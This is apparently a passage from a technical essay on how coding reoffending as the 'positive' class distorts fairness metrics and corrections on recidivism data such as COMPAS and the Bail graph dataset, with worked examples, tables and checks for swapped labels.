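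For the race comparison with logistic regression, Chakraborty and colleagues report an equal opportunity difference of 0.34 before tuning and an average odds difference of 0.25. The latter is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so if one gap is 0.34, the other is 0.16. The larger gap is the one they call equal opportunity, as one would expect if they computed it among people who reoffended. Their decision tree gives the same ordering, with gaps of 0.13 and 0.07. This is circumstantial evidence that they treated reoffending as the favourable outcome, partly because they compare white defendants with everyone else and not only with Black defendants, and only their code could confirm it. The average odds difference alone can't show which outcome they treated as favourable, because swapping the outcomes leaves its absolute value unchanged and they took absolute values throughout.

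The survey by Le Quy and colleagues has a related problem, because its scale for statistical parity has the wrong sign when the positive class is an unfavourable outcome. The survey names "good" as the positive class for German credit, but default for a dataset of Taiwanese credit card clients and rearrest for COMPAS. It calculates statistical parity as the unprotected group's rate of positive predictions minus the protected group's, and interprets values above zero as discrimination against the protected group and values below zero as "reverse discrimination".

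For COMPAS by race, the survey's own model scores −0.34, which on the printed scale is a large amount of reverse discrimination against white defendants. In fact, the model predicted rearrest far more often for Black defendants. The survey does not conclude that the model was biased against white defendants, and its introduction cites COMPAS as an example of bias against Black defendants. But its discussion of the parity scores compares absolute values, so it never mentions the minus sign.

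The survey reports the true positive and true negative rates for both groups, so a reader can correct the result. Among people with no new arrest, the model correctly predicted no arrest for 67.9 percent of Black defendants and 93.1 percent of white defendants. The equal opportunity difference is therefore −25.1 points. The true positive rates as printed would instead give 60.0 percent minus 20.6 percent, or +39.4 points.

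More recent papers differ in how clearly they identify the positive outcome. Chatterjee and Venkatesh (2026), in *Fairness dynamics in graph neural networks*, define equal opportunity as equal true positive rates and describe the prediction target as whether a person reoffended within two years. Taken literally, their equal opportunity gap concerns people who reoffended. Training three kinds of neural network made them more accurate but widened the gaps between Black and white defendants. This finding doesn't depend on which outcome is coded as positive, because the gap in equalized odds, which covers both outcomes, also widened. The equal opportunity figures alone would show only that the trained networks detected reoffending less evenly across the two groups.

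*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports gaps for equal opportunity and predictive equality side by side. For its uncorrected COMPAS model, the gaps are 0.26 (±0.06) and 0.19 (±0.05). The equal opportunity gap is again the larger, which hints that reoffending is the positive class, although the margins overlap. Reporting both measures makes the coding matter much less, because if the labels are swapped, the gap that a defendant's advocate should look at is in the next column.

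*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) calculates an error rate for the right people but gives it a confusing name. It tests equal opportunity by comparing how often a model predicts a return to prison for Black and white people who do not return. It correctly treats a higher rate for Black people as discrimination, and finds gaps of 4.2 to 8.8 points in four kinds of model. But it calls this a false negative rate. In the paper's notation, where 1 means a predicted return, it is a false positive rate, though the name would be right if staying out of prison were the positive class. A reader who saw only "black individuals have a higher false negative rate" could easily think that the models were failing to identify Black people who went back to prison, and so treating them leniently.

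Other papers avoid this error. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) defines y = 1 in all three of its datasets as the outcome more desirable for the individual, and gives not reoffending as the example. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* applies a method designed for job applications to COMPAS. The positive class could easily have been copied along with the formula, but the paper states that the favourable outcome in COMPAS is a low risk assessment.

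An analysis can code reoffending as positive and still be correct. Zafar and colleagues do this, and they report both error rates and explain whom each error hurts, making clear that a prediction of reoffending is not a benefit. Their model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 17 percent of white ones, which they call a relative disadvantage for Black defendants. It missed 31 percent of Black defendants who did reoffend and 61 percent of white ones, which they call a relative advantage for white defendants. They report the differences (Black minus white) with their signs, +0.18 and −0.30.

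The table sets out the papers that compare such rates on recidivism data.

| Paper | Class coded as positive or favourable | Rate compared | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | reoffending, listed as favourable | true positive rate, unsigned | probably those who reoffended |
| Chatterjee and Venkatesh | reoffending | true positive rate | those who reoffended, read literally |
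| *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* | probably reoffending | true and false positive rates | both classes |
| *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* | return to prison | false positive rate, called a false negative rate | those who did not return |
| Zafar and colleagues | reoffending, described as harmful to be predicted | false positive and false negative rates, signed | both classes |

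These papers illustrate different ways of handling the label, but they can't be used to estimate how common the error is. There seems to be no published count. A count would require checking the 81 articles in the 2022 survey and everything published since, including the code wherever the text doesn't specify the favourable outcome. Some articles could be ruled out quickly because swapping the labels wouldn't affect their results. For example, *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports equalized odds and demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) on COMPAS. A swap changes neither whether equalized odds is satisfied nor the size of the demographic parity gap.

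Anyone making the count would also have to check each paper's notation. Sahyouni and colleagues write Y for the prediction and Ŷ for the true label, the reverse of what Hardt and colleagues do. They use "EOD" for the equalized odds difference, while Chakraborty and colleagues use it for the equal opportunity difference. A reader who compares two columns headed "EOD" might therefore be comparing the equalized odds difference, which stays the same when the favourable and unfavourable labels are swapped, with the equal opportunity difference, which can change.

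### When the label is an answer to a question

The same choice arises when people make the decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) asked participants to grant or deny parole based on profiles drawn from COMPAS. It coded "deny parole" as the positive prediction, for consistency with earlier work in which the positive condition is reoffending. A true positive in its results is therefore a participant's decision to deny parole to someone who would reoffend.

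They explain this clearly, so a reader can translate the results. Their reason also helps explain why the coding persists. Once enough papers treat reoffending as positive, an author who reverses the coding makes their results harder to compare with everyone else's. Keeping the convention and explaining it in a sentence is a sensible compromise.

When researchers test a language model for fairness, the wording of the prompt determines whether "yes" is the favourable answer. It is favourable if the prompt asks whether the court should release a defendant, but unfavourable if it asks whether the defendant will be arrested again. A researcher who codes every "yes" as 1 and pools these answers with answers to questions about loans and jobs will count predictions of arrest as favourable outcomes.

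The simplest remedy is to word every question so that "yes" favours the person. A small drawback is that a model that tends to say "yes" whatever the question will look more lenient than it is. This tendency matters less when comparing groups if it affects them equally. A researcher who needs both wordings can instead record which answer is favourable for each prompt, much as AIF360 does for its datasets. The questions about release and arrest are not interchangeable in any case, since one asks for a decision and the other for a forecast.

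### Checks that catch a swapped label

The most effective check is to write the result as a sentence without the word "positive". For the Broward data, the sentence would be "Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS gave a low-risk rating to 55.2 percent of Black defendants and 76.5 percent of white defendants." This makes clear who these people are and whether the rating is good for them. The swapped result, written the same way, would give the share of defendants with a new arrest whom COMPAS rated high-risk, and few authors would call a high-risk rating an opportunity.

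Authors should also report the rates for both classes in each group, as Zafar and colleagues do. These four percentages take up little room, and a reader can use them to calculate equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds, whichever outcome is coded as positive.

The sign of each gap is also worth reporting, along with which group's rate was subtracted from the other's. Papers that rank methods by the size of the gap can print the signed values in an appendix. Authors also need to check these values, since the survey by Le Quy and colleagues included a revealing minus sign but did not comment on it.

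Checking base rates is another easy safeguard. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* lists how common the favourable outcome is in each group before any model is involved. In its filtered COMPAS data, 52.3 percent of Black defendants and 39.1 percent of white defendants reoffended. If the supposedly favourable column has averages of 0.523 and 0.391, it records reoffending. After a correct recoding, the averages should be 0.477 and 0.609. The same check works on the German credit data of Jones and colleagues, where the average of 0.70 shows that 1 means good credit, because about 70 percent of the applicants are good credit risks.

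Running the software on data with a known answer is still necessary. A toy dataset of eight people is enough if the two codings give different results on it. Suppose groups A and B each contain two people who reoffend and two who do not, A is the disadvantaged group, and the model flags people as follows.

| | Two people who reoffend | Two people who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | both flagged | both flagged |
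| Group B | both flagged | neither flagged |

The model gives a low-risk rating to everyone in B who doesn't reoffend and to no one in A who doesn't. The equal opportunity difference should therefore be −1, the worst possible score for A. If the software returns 0, the labels are swapped and it is comparing the people who reoffend, all of whom the model flagged. If it returns +1, either the software subtracts the groups in the opposite order or the programmer recoded the outcomes but not the predictions. Accuracy distinguishes those two cases, because it is 75 percent when the columns match and 25 percent when only one of them has been recoded. A function that reports absolute values will return 1 for a correct coding, so it can still reveal a swap but not whether the groups are in the right order.

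The eight rows should go through the same loader, recoding and fairness function as the real data. Testing the fairness function alone would miss the problem, because the function usually works as documented on whatever column it receives.

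## The "bail" graph dataset, whose positive class appears to be reoffending

Researchers also test fairness methods on a graph dataset often called Bail. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduced it as the Recidivism graph. Published figures suggest that a label of 1 means reoffending, but the two classes are named "bail" and "no bail", so a reader would naturally assume that 1 means bail, the favourable outcome.

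### A graph of people with similar records

A graph here is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by lines (edges). Each of the 18,876 nodes in the Recidivism graph represents a person with 18 recorded attributes, such as race and criminal history. Agarwal and colleagues joined two people if the similarity of their attributes reached 60 percent of the maximum. This gave 321,308 edges, so each person is joined to about 34 others on average. An edge means that two people's records look alike, not that they knew each other. A graph neural network then predicts a person's label from their own attributes and those of the people they are joined to.

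The paper's method, NIFTY, trains such a network on altered copies of the graph. In some copies it switches a person's recorded race, and in others it slightly changes other attributes or drops a few edges. It penalises the network when these alterations change its internal description of the person, and it also limits how much the network's weights can amplify a small change. The main aim is to keep predictions from depending on race. Switching the recorded race changed the prediction for 9.02 percent of people in the test data with a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) trained without NIFTY, and for 0.84 percent with NIFTY. This result doesn't depend on how the label is coded, because it measures only whether predictions change.

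The equal opportunity result depends on which outcome is coded as y = 1, because Agarwal and colleagues measure the absolute difference between racial groups in the true positive rate for that class. For the GCN, NIFTY reduced this gap from 5.93 to 2.99 percentage points, while F1 fell from 77.5 to 69.2 percent. Results were mixed for the four other types of network they tested.

| Type of network | Gap without NIFTY (points) | Gap with NIFTY (points) |
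|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5.93 | 2.99 |
| GIN | 6.83 | 5.17 |
| JK | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Infomax | 3.04 | 3.43 |
| GraphSAGE | 2.16 | 5.23 |

The GCN's improvement may also partly reflect how the researchers chose which version of each model to test. Qian, Mao and colleagues point out in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024) that Agarwal and colleagues used one selection rule for NIFTY and another for FairGNN, a rival method. On the German credit data, switching between those two rules changed NIFTY's equal opportunity gap from 4.62 to 1.02 points. Qian and colleagues then reran the comparison with a single rule for every method. On Bail, the gap was 4.31 points for the plain GCN and 4.47 with NIFTY, well within each other's margins. An ordinary neural network that ignored the edges had a gap of 4.42 points and was more accurate than either. It is therefore doubtful that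 NIFTY narrows the gap on this dataset, which is a separate issue from which defendants the gap describes.

### One label, several descriptions

Agarwal and colleagues define "bail" as being unlikely to commit a violent crime if released, and "no bail" as being likely to commit one. They also write that all 18,876 defendants "got released on bail". If so, the label can't record whether a court granted bail, since everyone would have the same value. "Bail" would have to mean something like "should get bail, given what happened next". Their appendix widens the predicted crime to "violent or nonviolent", which makes the outcome even less clear. The laboratory's project page, *Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, repeats the narrower definition.

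Two earlier papers from Lakkaraju's group describe what seem to be the same or closely related records. Both are about recourse, the changes a person could make to get a better prediction from a model. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) uses a bail dataset that also has 18,876 defendants. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) uses about 8,000 records that it calls bail outcomes. The label in both is high or low risk of reoffending.

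| Source | People in the data | What the label distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rawal and Lakkaraju | defendants from an anonymous county | high or low risk of committing crimes on bail |
| Ross and colleagues | defendants from two state courts, 1990–2009 | high or low risk of recidivism |
| Agarwal and colleagues | defendants released on bail by state courts, 1990–2009 | bail or no bail, defined by likely violent crime |
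| Qian and colleagues | not described beyond race | bail or no bail |

In the recourse papers, 1 is the desired prediction, because recourse means changing a person's prediction from 0 to 1. Someone who knew those papers would reasonably expect 1 to mean low risk in the graph as well. But Agarwal and colleagues don't specify which class is 1, and the short name gives later users less information. PyGDebias, a Python library of methods for making graph models fairer, lists the dataset simply as "Bail", alongside "German" and "Credit".

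### Working out the positive class from accuracy and F1

If a paper reports accuracy and F1, readers can roughly estimate the size of the positive class, even if the paper never defines that class. The estimate helps identify which outcome is labelled positive here, because reoffending and not reoffending are unlikely to be equally common.

Let t be the share of all test cases that are true positives, and let e be the error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy. False positives and false negatives together make up e, so the formula for F1 becomes

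F1 = 2t / (2t + e)

and solving for t gives

t = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

The positive class consists of the true positives and the false negatives, so its size must lie between t, if every error is a false positive, and t + e, if every error is a false negative.

Qian and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.13 percent and an F1 of 82.43 percent for the ordinary neural network on Bail. The error rate is therefore 0.1187, and the share of test cases that are true positives is t = 0.8243 × 0.1187 / (2 × 0.1757), or about 0.28. The positive class therefore makes up between 28 and 40 percent of the test data, depending on how many of the errors are false negatives. Their table also gives results for the same kind of network on two lending datasets, German credit and Credit, which covers credit card clients.

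| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 | Size of positive class, from the formula | Size of y = 1, from counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 88.13% | 82.43% | 28% to 40% | 7,104 of 18,876 (37.6%) |
| German credit | 71.36% | 82.29% | 67% to 95% | 700 of 1,000 (70.0%) |
| Credit | 76.91% | 86.32% | 73% to 96% | 23,364 of 30,000 (77.9%) |

The formula assumes that F1 describes class 1. Some software averages the F1 scores of the two classes with equal weight, but that average cannot exceed accuracy, and in both lending datasets the reported F1 is about ten points above accuracy. The figures are also averages over several runs, so the limits are approximate. This approximation matters little for Bail, because the other three methods in the table (the GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY) also give ranges below half, the highest upper limit being 47 percent for NIFTY.

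The last column comes from counts that Qian and colleagues print elsewhere, so the formula isn't needed for this one paper. They split each dataset into four groups by the sensitive attribute s (race in Bail) and the label y. For Bail, the counts are 5,457 and 3,860 in one racial group, and 6,315 and 3,244 in the other. The paper doesn't say which count in each pair is for y = 1, but the order can be worked out from its edge percentages. In the German data, 31 percent of all edges join two people with s = 0 and y = 1, and only 6 percent join two people with s = 0 and y = 0. The counts for these s = 0 groups are 191 and 499, and the larger group should have far more edges, so the second count in each pair must be for y = 1. The pattern is even stronger in the Credit data. Bail therefore has 3,860 + 3,244 = 7,104 people with y = 1, which is within the range given by the formula.

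The minority class in Bail, the 38 percent of people with y = 1, probably consists of those who reoffended in some way. If y = 1 meant "bail" as Agarwal and colleagues define it, only that 38 percent would be unlikely to commit a violent crime after release, and the other 62 percent would be likely to. That would be an extraordinary rate of violence among people whom courts had chosen to release.

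Ross and colleagues' results support this reading. They describe the majority label in their bail data as positive, which in a recourse paper means low risk. The formula and their recall of 0.968 imply that this class makes up about 63.5 percent of their data, close to the 62.4 percent with y = 0 in the graph. If the two papers used the same records, as the column names discussed below suggest, the people whom Ross and colleagues coded as 1 appear to be coded as 0 in the graph.

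### Three datasets in one column

Agarwal and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both report equal opportunity for German credit, Credit and Bail under the same heading. In German credit, the 70 percent with y = 1 are the good borrowers. In Credit, 78 percent of clients have y = 1, and these must be the clients who did not default, because a card company could not survive long with a default rate that high. For these two datasets, the column measures equal opportunity as intended.

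In Bail, the same column apparently compares how often a model flags people who reoffended, and leaves out the 11,772 people with y = 0. Agarwal and colleagues also report that NIFTY lowers the equal opportunity gap by 34.70 percent on average across the three datasets. That average combines how models treat good borrowers with how well they detect reoffending.

Readers can't work out the correct equal opportunity gap for Bail, which is the gap among people who do not reoffend, from the published figures. For the plain GCN, Qian and colleagues report a gap of 4.31 points in true positive rates and 7.43 points in the overall share of people flagged (predicted as 1), both without signs. This example assumes that the test data have the same mix of people as the full dataset and that the GCN flags the group with more reoffenders more often overall, as one would expect. If it also flags that group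 more often among people who reoffend, the correct gap is only about 1.3 points. If it flags that group less often among people who reoffend, the correct gap is about 6.5 points. The correct gap could therefore be much smaller or much larger than the published 4.31 points, and readers would need the missing signs to tell which.

### Prison releases in North Carolina

The number 18,876 also appears in much older data. Schmidt and Witte (1988), in *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980*, describe two files of people released from the state's prisons, one covering July 1977 to June 1978 and the other July 1979 to June 1980. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research archives the files as number 8987. After Schmidt and Witte removed 130 defective records from each, the first file had 9,327 people and the second 9,549, for a total of 18,876.

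Each record has 19 variables. One of them, RECID, is 1 if the person had returned to a North Carolina prison by the time researchers searched the state's records in April 1984, and 0 otherwise. If RECID is the label, 18 variables remain, which is the number of attributes in the Recidivism graph.

Ross and colleagues provide a more direct link. They cite Schmidt and Witte as their source, and their appendix lists the 16 columns they used, starting with WHITE, ALCHY, JUNKY and SUPER and ending with FOLLOW. These are the first 16 variables in Schmidt and Witte's codebook, with the same names and in the same order. Their list leaves out the remaining three, RECID, TIME and FILE.

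Several of the columns make no sense for people awaiting trial. TSERVD is the number of months a person served in prison, WORKREL records whether they took part in a work release programme there, and RULE counts the prison rules they broke. Ross and colleagues treat RULE as something a person could change to get a better prediction, but a defendant at a bail hearing may never have been to prison and could do little to change it.

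The published descriptions of the graph don't fit this history. Agarwal and colleagues date the data to 1990–2009 and attribute them to an article by Jordan and Freiburger on race and sentencing. Ross and colleagues give the same dates but cite a codebook from 1988, which could hardly describe later records. Their mention of "two different U.S. state courts" may come from a misunderstanding of the two files.

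However, Rawal and Lakkaraju appear to have used variables that the codebook lacks. To test whether people could spot a biased model, they wrote a deliberately unfair set of rules for bail, with conditions such as whether a person has a job or pays rent, and then used their bail data to see if their method could recover the rules. Either they had more information about the defendants than the codebook lists, or their 18,876 defendants came from somewhere else and the match in numbers is a coincidence.

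The graph's match with these files seems unlikely to be a coincidence, because the number of people matches exactly, the number of attributes fits, and the same laboratory had used columns from these files a year earlier. But this is still an inference. Agarwal and colleagues released the data with their code, but the README does not name the label column, so confirming it means checking the data file and the code that loads it. If the loading code uses RECID as the outcome without recoding it, then y = 1 means a return to prison. Another check is to count the people with RECID = 1 in the two original files. The count should be 7,104 if the graph uses the column unchanged.

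The codebook also affects the racial comparison, because it codes WHITE as 0 for Black people and 1 for everyone else, including the small number of Native American, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. If the graph uses this column for race, its "white" group includes them too. With RECID as the label, the counts from Qian and colleagues would mean that 3,860 of 9,317 Black people returned to prison (41.4 percent), compared with 3,244 of 9,559 others (33.9 percent).

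### Missing values and a possible leak

If the records do come from North Carolina, the codebook gives two further reasons for caution. The first is that 4,709 people in the earlier file and 3,810 in the later one lack information on at least one variable. For all 8,519 people (45 percent of the total), the columns for serious alcohol problems (ALCHY) and hard drug use (JUNKY) contain a 0 that Schmidt and Witte call "meaningless". A model that uses this 0 as it stands will treat people whose history is unknown as having neither problem.

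Other columns also code missing values as numbers, using 0 for years of schooling and −9 for the number of previous prison terms. Unless someone cleaned these values first, they also distort the graph, because Agarwal and colleagues drew edges between people with similar attributes. Two people could be neighbours partly because the same information is missing for both.

The second problem is more serious, because one of the 18 attributes may reveal the label. TIME is the number of months between a person's release and their return to prison. It has no meaning for someone who never returned, and the files usually record it as 0, or occasionally as the full length of the follow-up period. A network could therefore learn that a person went back to prison if TIME is above 0 and shorter than the follow-up period, which is in another column. This rule would miss only a few people, such as those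 who returned within about two weeks, whose TIME rounds down to 0.

No real risk tool could use TIME, since nobody knows when a person will return to prison until it happens. Ross and colleagues left it out, and their ordinary neural network was right for 64.3 percent of people, barely better than the 63.5 percent or so that would come from rating everyone low-risk. Qian and colleagues' ordinary neural network reached 88 percent on the graph dataset. Predictions of reoffending from a few background facts are rarely that good, and a leak through TIME would explain the difference.

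The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Ross and colleagues had fewer than half as many records, and they chose their cut-off to maximise F1 rather than accuracy. Also, if TIME was among the network's inputs, one might expect its predictions to be almost always correct. Its lower accuracy may be partly due to Qian and colleagues' selection rule, which accepts a version of the model with up to 10 percent lower performance than the best one if its fairness gaps are smaller. The most accurate version could have been several points better than the one in their table.

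Anyone with the data can test for a leak in a few minutes by checking how many labels the simple rule about TIME gets right. Accuracy close to 100 percent would confirm that the attributes reveal the label. Fixing the leak requires deleting TIME and then rebuilding the edges, because if Agarwal and colleagues included TIME when they measured similarity, the original edges would still connect people who returned to prison after similar intervals.

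A leak would make the equal opportunity figures hard to interpret under either coding. The true positive rate is supposed to show how well a model identifies members of the positive class from what a court could know beforehand. If TIME partly reveals the outcome, a small racial gap may mean only that it does so equally well for both groups. The same network without TIME could have a much larger gap, or one in the opposite direction.

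## What happens when a model is corrected with the labels swapped

Researchers use equal opportunity to correct models as well as to evaluate them. They can adjust a model's predictions after training, constrain the training, or give some people in the training data more weight. For each method, they have to specify which class is positive. If they choose reoffending, the correction equalises how often the model flags people in each group who reoffend, and some defendants get a different rating than they would if not reoffending were the positive class.

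### Changing the ratings after training

Hardt and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the model alone and changes some of its outputs at random. It uses only a person's group and the model's original prediction. With two groups and two possible predictions, the rule consists of four probabilities,

Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a)

where Ỹ is the corrected prediction. A rule that changes nothing sets this probability to 1 for everyone with a prediction of 1, and to 0 for everyone else. Raising the 0 for one group turns some of its negative predictions into positive ones, and lowering the 1 does the opposite. A computer then finds the four probabilities that satisfy the fairness constraint with the lowest expected loss.

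The choice of positive class affects the correction through its constraint, which for equal opportunity requires the groups' true positive rates to match. But the rule has no information about who will reoffend, so everyone in the same group with the same prediction has the same chance of having it changed. A correction designed around people who reoffend therefore also changes the ratings of people who don't.

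In the Broward County counts, with reoffending as the positive class, COMPAS flagged 72.0 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 52.3 percent of the white defendants who did. One way to close this gap is to flag each unflagged white defendant with probability 0.414, since 0.523 + 0.477 × 0.414 is about 0.720. This flags about 191 more white defendants who had a new arrest and about 471 more who did not. It raises the false positive rate for white defendants from 23.5 to 55.1 percent, above the 44.8 percent for Black defendants.

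The other way is to remove each Black defendant's flag with a probability of 0.274. About 221 Black defendants who had no new arrest then lose their flags, and the false positive rate for Black defendants falls to 32.6 percent, still 9.1 points above the white rate. A researcher could report either result as "equal opportunity", although in both cases Black and white defendants who had no new arrest get low-risk ratings at different rates.

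With a low-risk rating coded as the favourable outcome, the rule has to equalise the ratings of people with no new arrest. It can remove each flagged Black defendant's flag with probability 0.477, which spares about 384 people who had no new arrest. Or it can flag each unflagged white defendant with probability 0.279, which wrongly flags about 318 more people and helps no Black defendants.

| Coding and correction | Flagged, no new arrest (Black / white) | Flagged, new arrest (Black / white) | Extra wrong ratings |
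|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.8% / 23.5% | 72.0% / 52.3% | – |
| Swapped, flag white defendants | 44.8% / 55.1% | 72.0% / 72.0% | 280 |
| Swapped, unflag Black defendants | 32.6% / 23.5% | 52.3% / 52.3% | 155 |
| Correct, unflag Black defendants | 23.5% / 23.5% | 37.7% / 52.3% | 269 |
| Correct, flag white defendants | 44.8% / 44.8% | 72.0% / 65.6% | 189 |

The last column is the net increase in wrong ratings among the 6,150 defendants, counting both wrong flags and missed reoffenders. The rule selects the correction with the smallest increase. If the two kinds of error count equally, that means unflagging Black defendants under the swapped coding and flagging white defendants under the correct coding. On these counts, the correct coding gives the harsher result, which suggests that fixing the label is not enough.

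How a researcher weights the two errors can reverse both choices. If a wrong flag counts as more than about 11 percent worse than a missed reoffender, the correctly coded rule removes flags from Black defendants instead. The swapped rule starts flagging white defendants if a missed reoffender counts as more than about 22 percent worse than a wrong flag, which would not be an extreme view for a court.

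Randomly changing ratings would be hard to defend in court, because two defendants of the same race with the same score could get different ratings. If the model gives a full score instead of a yes-or-no flag, equal opportunity can be reached without randomness by giving each group its own cut-off, as Hardt and colleagues did with credit scores. Both methods use race to decide a person's rating, and Zafar and colleagues point out that anti-discrimination law may prohibit this.

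### A correction of COMPAS that allows for detention

The calculation above uses the recorded outcomes as they are, but a defendant in jail has little chance to reoffend. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) therefore compares error rates based on Y⁰, the outcome that would have occurred if courts had released everyone. The counterfactual false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would not reoffend if released, Pr(S = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a), where S is the risk rating. The counterfactual false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who would reoffend if released.

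Nobody observes Y⁰ for people who stayed in jail, so Mishler and colleagues estimate it. ProPublica's data do not record whom the courts released, so the researchers count defendants as released if they left jail within three days of arrest. By this rule, 3,645 of the 5,278 defendants were released. The researchers fit one model to the released defendants to estimate how likely people with given characteristics are to reoffend, and a second model to estimate how likely such people are to be in jail. They start with the first model's estimate for each person. For released people, they then add the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, weighted more heavily when similar people usually stayed in jail.

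The estimates assume that detention is effectively random among people who match on race, COMPAS rating, sex, age band, number of prior crimes and seriousness of the charge. That is a strong assumption, because judges see much more information than these factors. Mishler and colleagues present the COMPAS analysis mainly as an illustration of their method.

The correction is a version of Hardt and colleagues' random rule that weights both kinds of error equally and allows a gap of at most 5 points between Black and white defendants in each counterfactual error rate. It changed 9 percent of Black defendants' high-risk ratings to low and 23 percent of white defendants' low-risk ratings to high. It left both groups' other ratings unchanged.

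| Estimated rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who would not reoffend, flagged | 43% | 39% |
| White defendants who would not reoffend, flagged | 24% | 42% |
| Black defendants who would reoffend, not flagged | 30% | 36% |
| White defendants who would reoffend, not flagged | 53% | 41% |

The constraint covers both classes, as equalized odds does, so swapping the labels would not have changed this result. But among people who would not reoffend, the rates of wrong flags became more equal mostly because the model wrongly flagged more white defendants. Their rate rose by 18 points, while the rate for Black defendants fell by 4. The margins are wide, roughly 5 to 7 points either way. The overall error rate rose from 36 to 39 percent.

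Mishler and colleagues add that requiring equal false negative rates and dropping the limit on false positive rates gives "counterfactual equal opportunity". In their notation Y = 1 is the adverse outcome, so on COMPAS this version would equalise the rate at which reoffenders are detected in each group, which is equal opportunity with the label swapped. The same coding is right for their example of a school district that assigns tutors to students likely to fail, because flagged students get help and those who would otherwise fail are the ones who should get it.

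### Constraints during training

Zafar and colleagues build the fairness condition into the training of a logistic regression. The model uses a boundary to separate predicted reoffenders from everyone else, and each misclassified person lies some distance on the wrong side of it. The method accepts only boundaries for which the covariance between race and these distances is close to zero, so that the errors don't fall mainly on one group.

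The researcher has to choose whose errors count. Let y be +1 for a person who reoffended and −1 for a person who did not, and let d be the person's distance from the boundary, with a positive d meaning a prediction of reoffending. To equalise false negative rates, the method uses

g = min(0, ½(1 + y) · y · d)

For anyone who did not reoffend, y is −1, so 1 + y is zero and the person drops out of the constraint. Replacing 1 + y with 1 − y drops the people who reoffended instead and equalises false positive rates. The swapped and correct versions of equal opportunity therefore differ by a single sign. Other methods add the gap to the training loss as a penalty instead of limiting it, but they also have to calculate it in one class or the other.

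Zafar and colleagues ran both versions and Hardt and colleagues' method on COMPAS, so their paper is a direct test of changing the positive class. The gaps below are the Black rate minus the white rate, in percentage points.

| Correction | Class it equalises | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.8% | +18 | −30 |
| Zafar and colleagues | did not reoffend (correct) | 66.0% | +6 | −14 |
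| Zafar and colleagues | reoffended (swapped) | 66.2% | +3 | −10 |
| Hardt and colleagues | did not reoffend (correct) | 65.9% | +2 | −8 |
| Hardt and colleagues | reoffended (swapped) | 65.3% | −6 | −1 |

With Hardt and colleagues' method, the swapped version overcorrects, and white defendants who did not reoffend have a false positive rate 6 points higher than that of their Black counterparts. With the constrained training, the swapped version does slightly better than the correct one even on false positives. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the training set of 2,639 people was too small for their method to fully remove the gaps, so a 3-point difference between the versions probably means little.

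The swapped corrections help only because the uncorrected model flags Black defendants more often in both classes. Flagging fewer of them, or more white defendants, reduces both gaps at first. If a model instead works less well for one group, the swapped correction can widen one of the gaps. Zafar and colleagues generated data in which one group had higher rates of both errors, with a gap of 25 points in false positives and 14 in false negatives. Equalising only the false negative rates raised the gap in false positives to 55 points with their method and to 41 with that of Hardt and colleagues.

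The earlier example of two invented groups shows why. The score flags 60 of 100 reoffenders and 40 of 100 others in group A, but 80 and 20 in group B. With swapped labels, the correction that adds the fewest errors is to flag half of the unflagged people in A. This catches 20 more reoffenders but also flags 30 more people who do not reoffend, which raises the number wrongly flagged to 70 in A, while B still has 20. With the correct labels, the correction that adds the fewest errors is to unflag half of the flagged people in A, which leaves 20 wrongly flagged people in each group.

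### Reweighting the training data

A third kind of correction changes how much each person counts in training. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, train a model, compare each group's true positive rate with the overall rate, adjust the weights and train again. Each group has a coefficient λ, which starts at 0 and goes up when the group's true positive rate is too low. For a person who belongs to one group, the weight is

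- e^λ / (1 + e^λ) if the label is 1
- 1 / (1 + e^λ) if the label is 0

At λ = 0, both weights are 0.5. At λ = 1, they are 0.73 and 0.27, so the group's positive examples count nearly three times as much as its negative ones.

If 1 means reoffending and the model misses more white reoffenders than Black ones, the coefficient for white defendants rises. Training then gives more weight to white defendants who reoffended and less to those who did not. The next model flags more white defendants, including some who would not reoffend. The coefficient for Black defendants falls, with the opposite effect.

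If 1 means no new arrest, the weights on COMPAS-like data move in the same directions as under the swapped coding. Black defendants who did not reoffend get low-risk ratings too rarely, so their weights increase, and the next model flags fewer Black defendants. The two codings differ in when the adjustment stops. Under the swapped coding, it stops when the model detects reoffenders equally well across racial groups, even if a gap remains among people who do not reoffend.

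In Jiang and Nachum's experiment on COMPAS, reweighting reduced the violation of equal opportunity from 0.237 to 0.077, while the error rate rose from 31.5 to 33.6 percent. They describe the task as predicting recidivism, so presumably the positive class was reoffending and the model detected reoffenders at more similar rates across groups after reweighting. They report one violation figure per method, without rates for each group, so a reader cannot tell whether reweighting helped anyone who did not reoffend.

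### Balancing each class in turn

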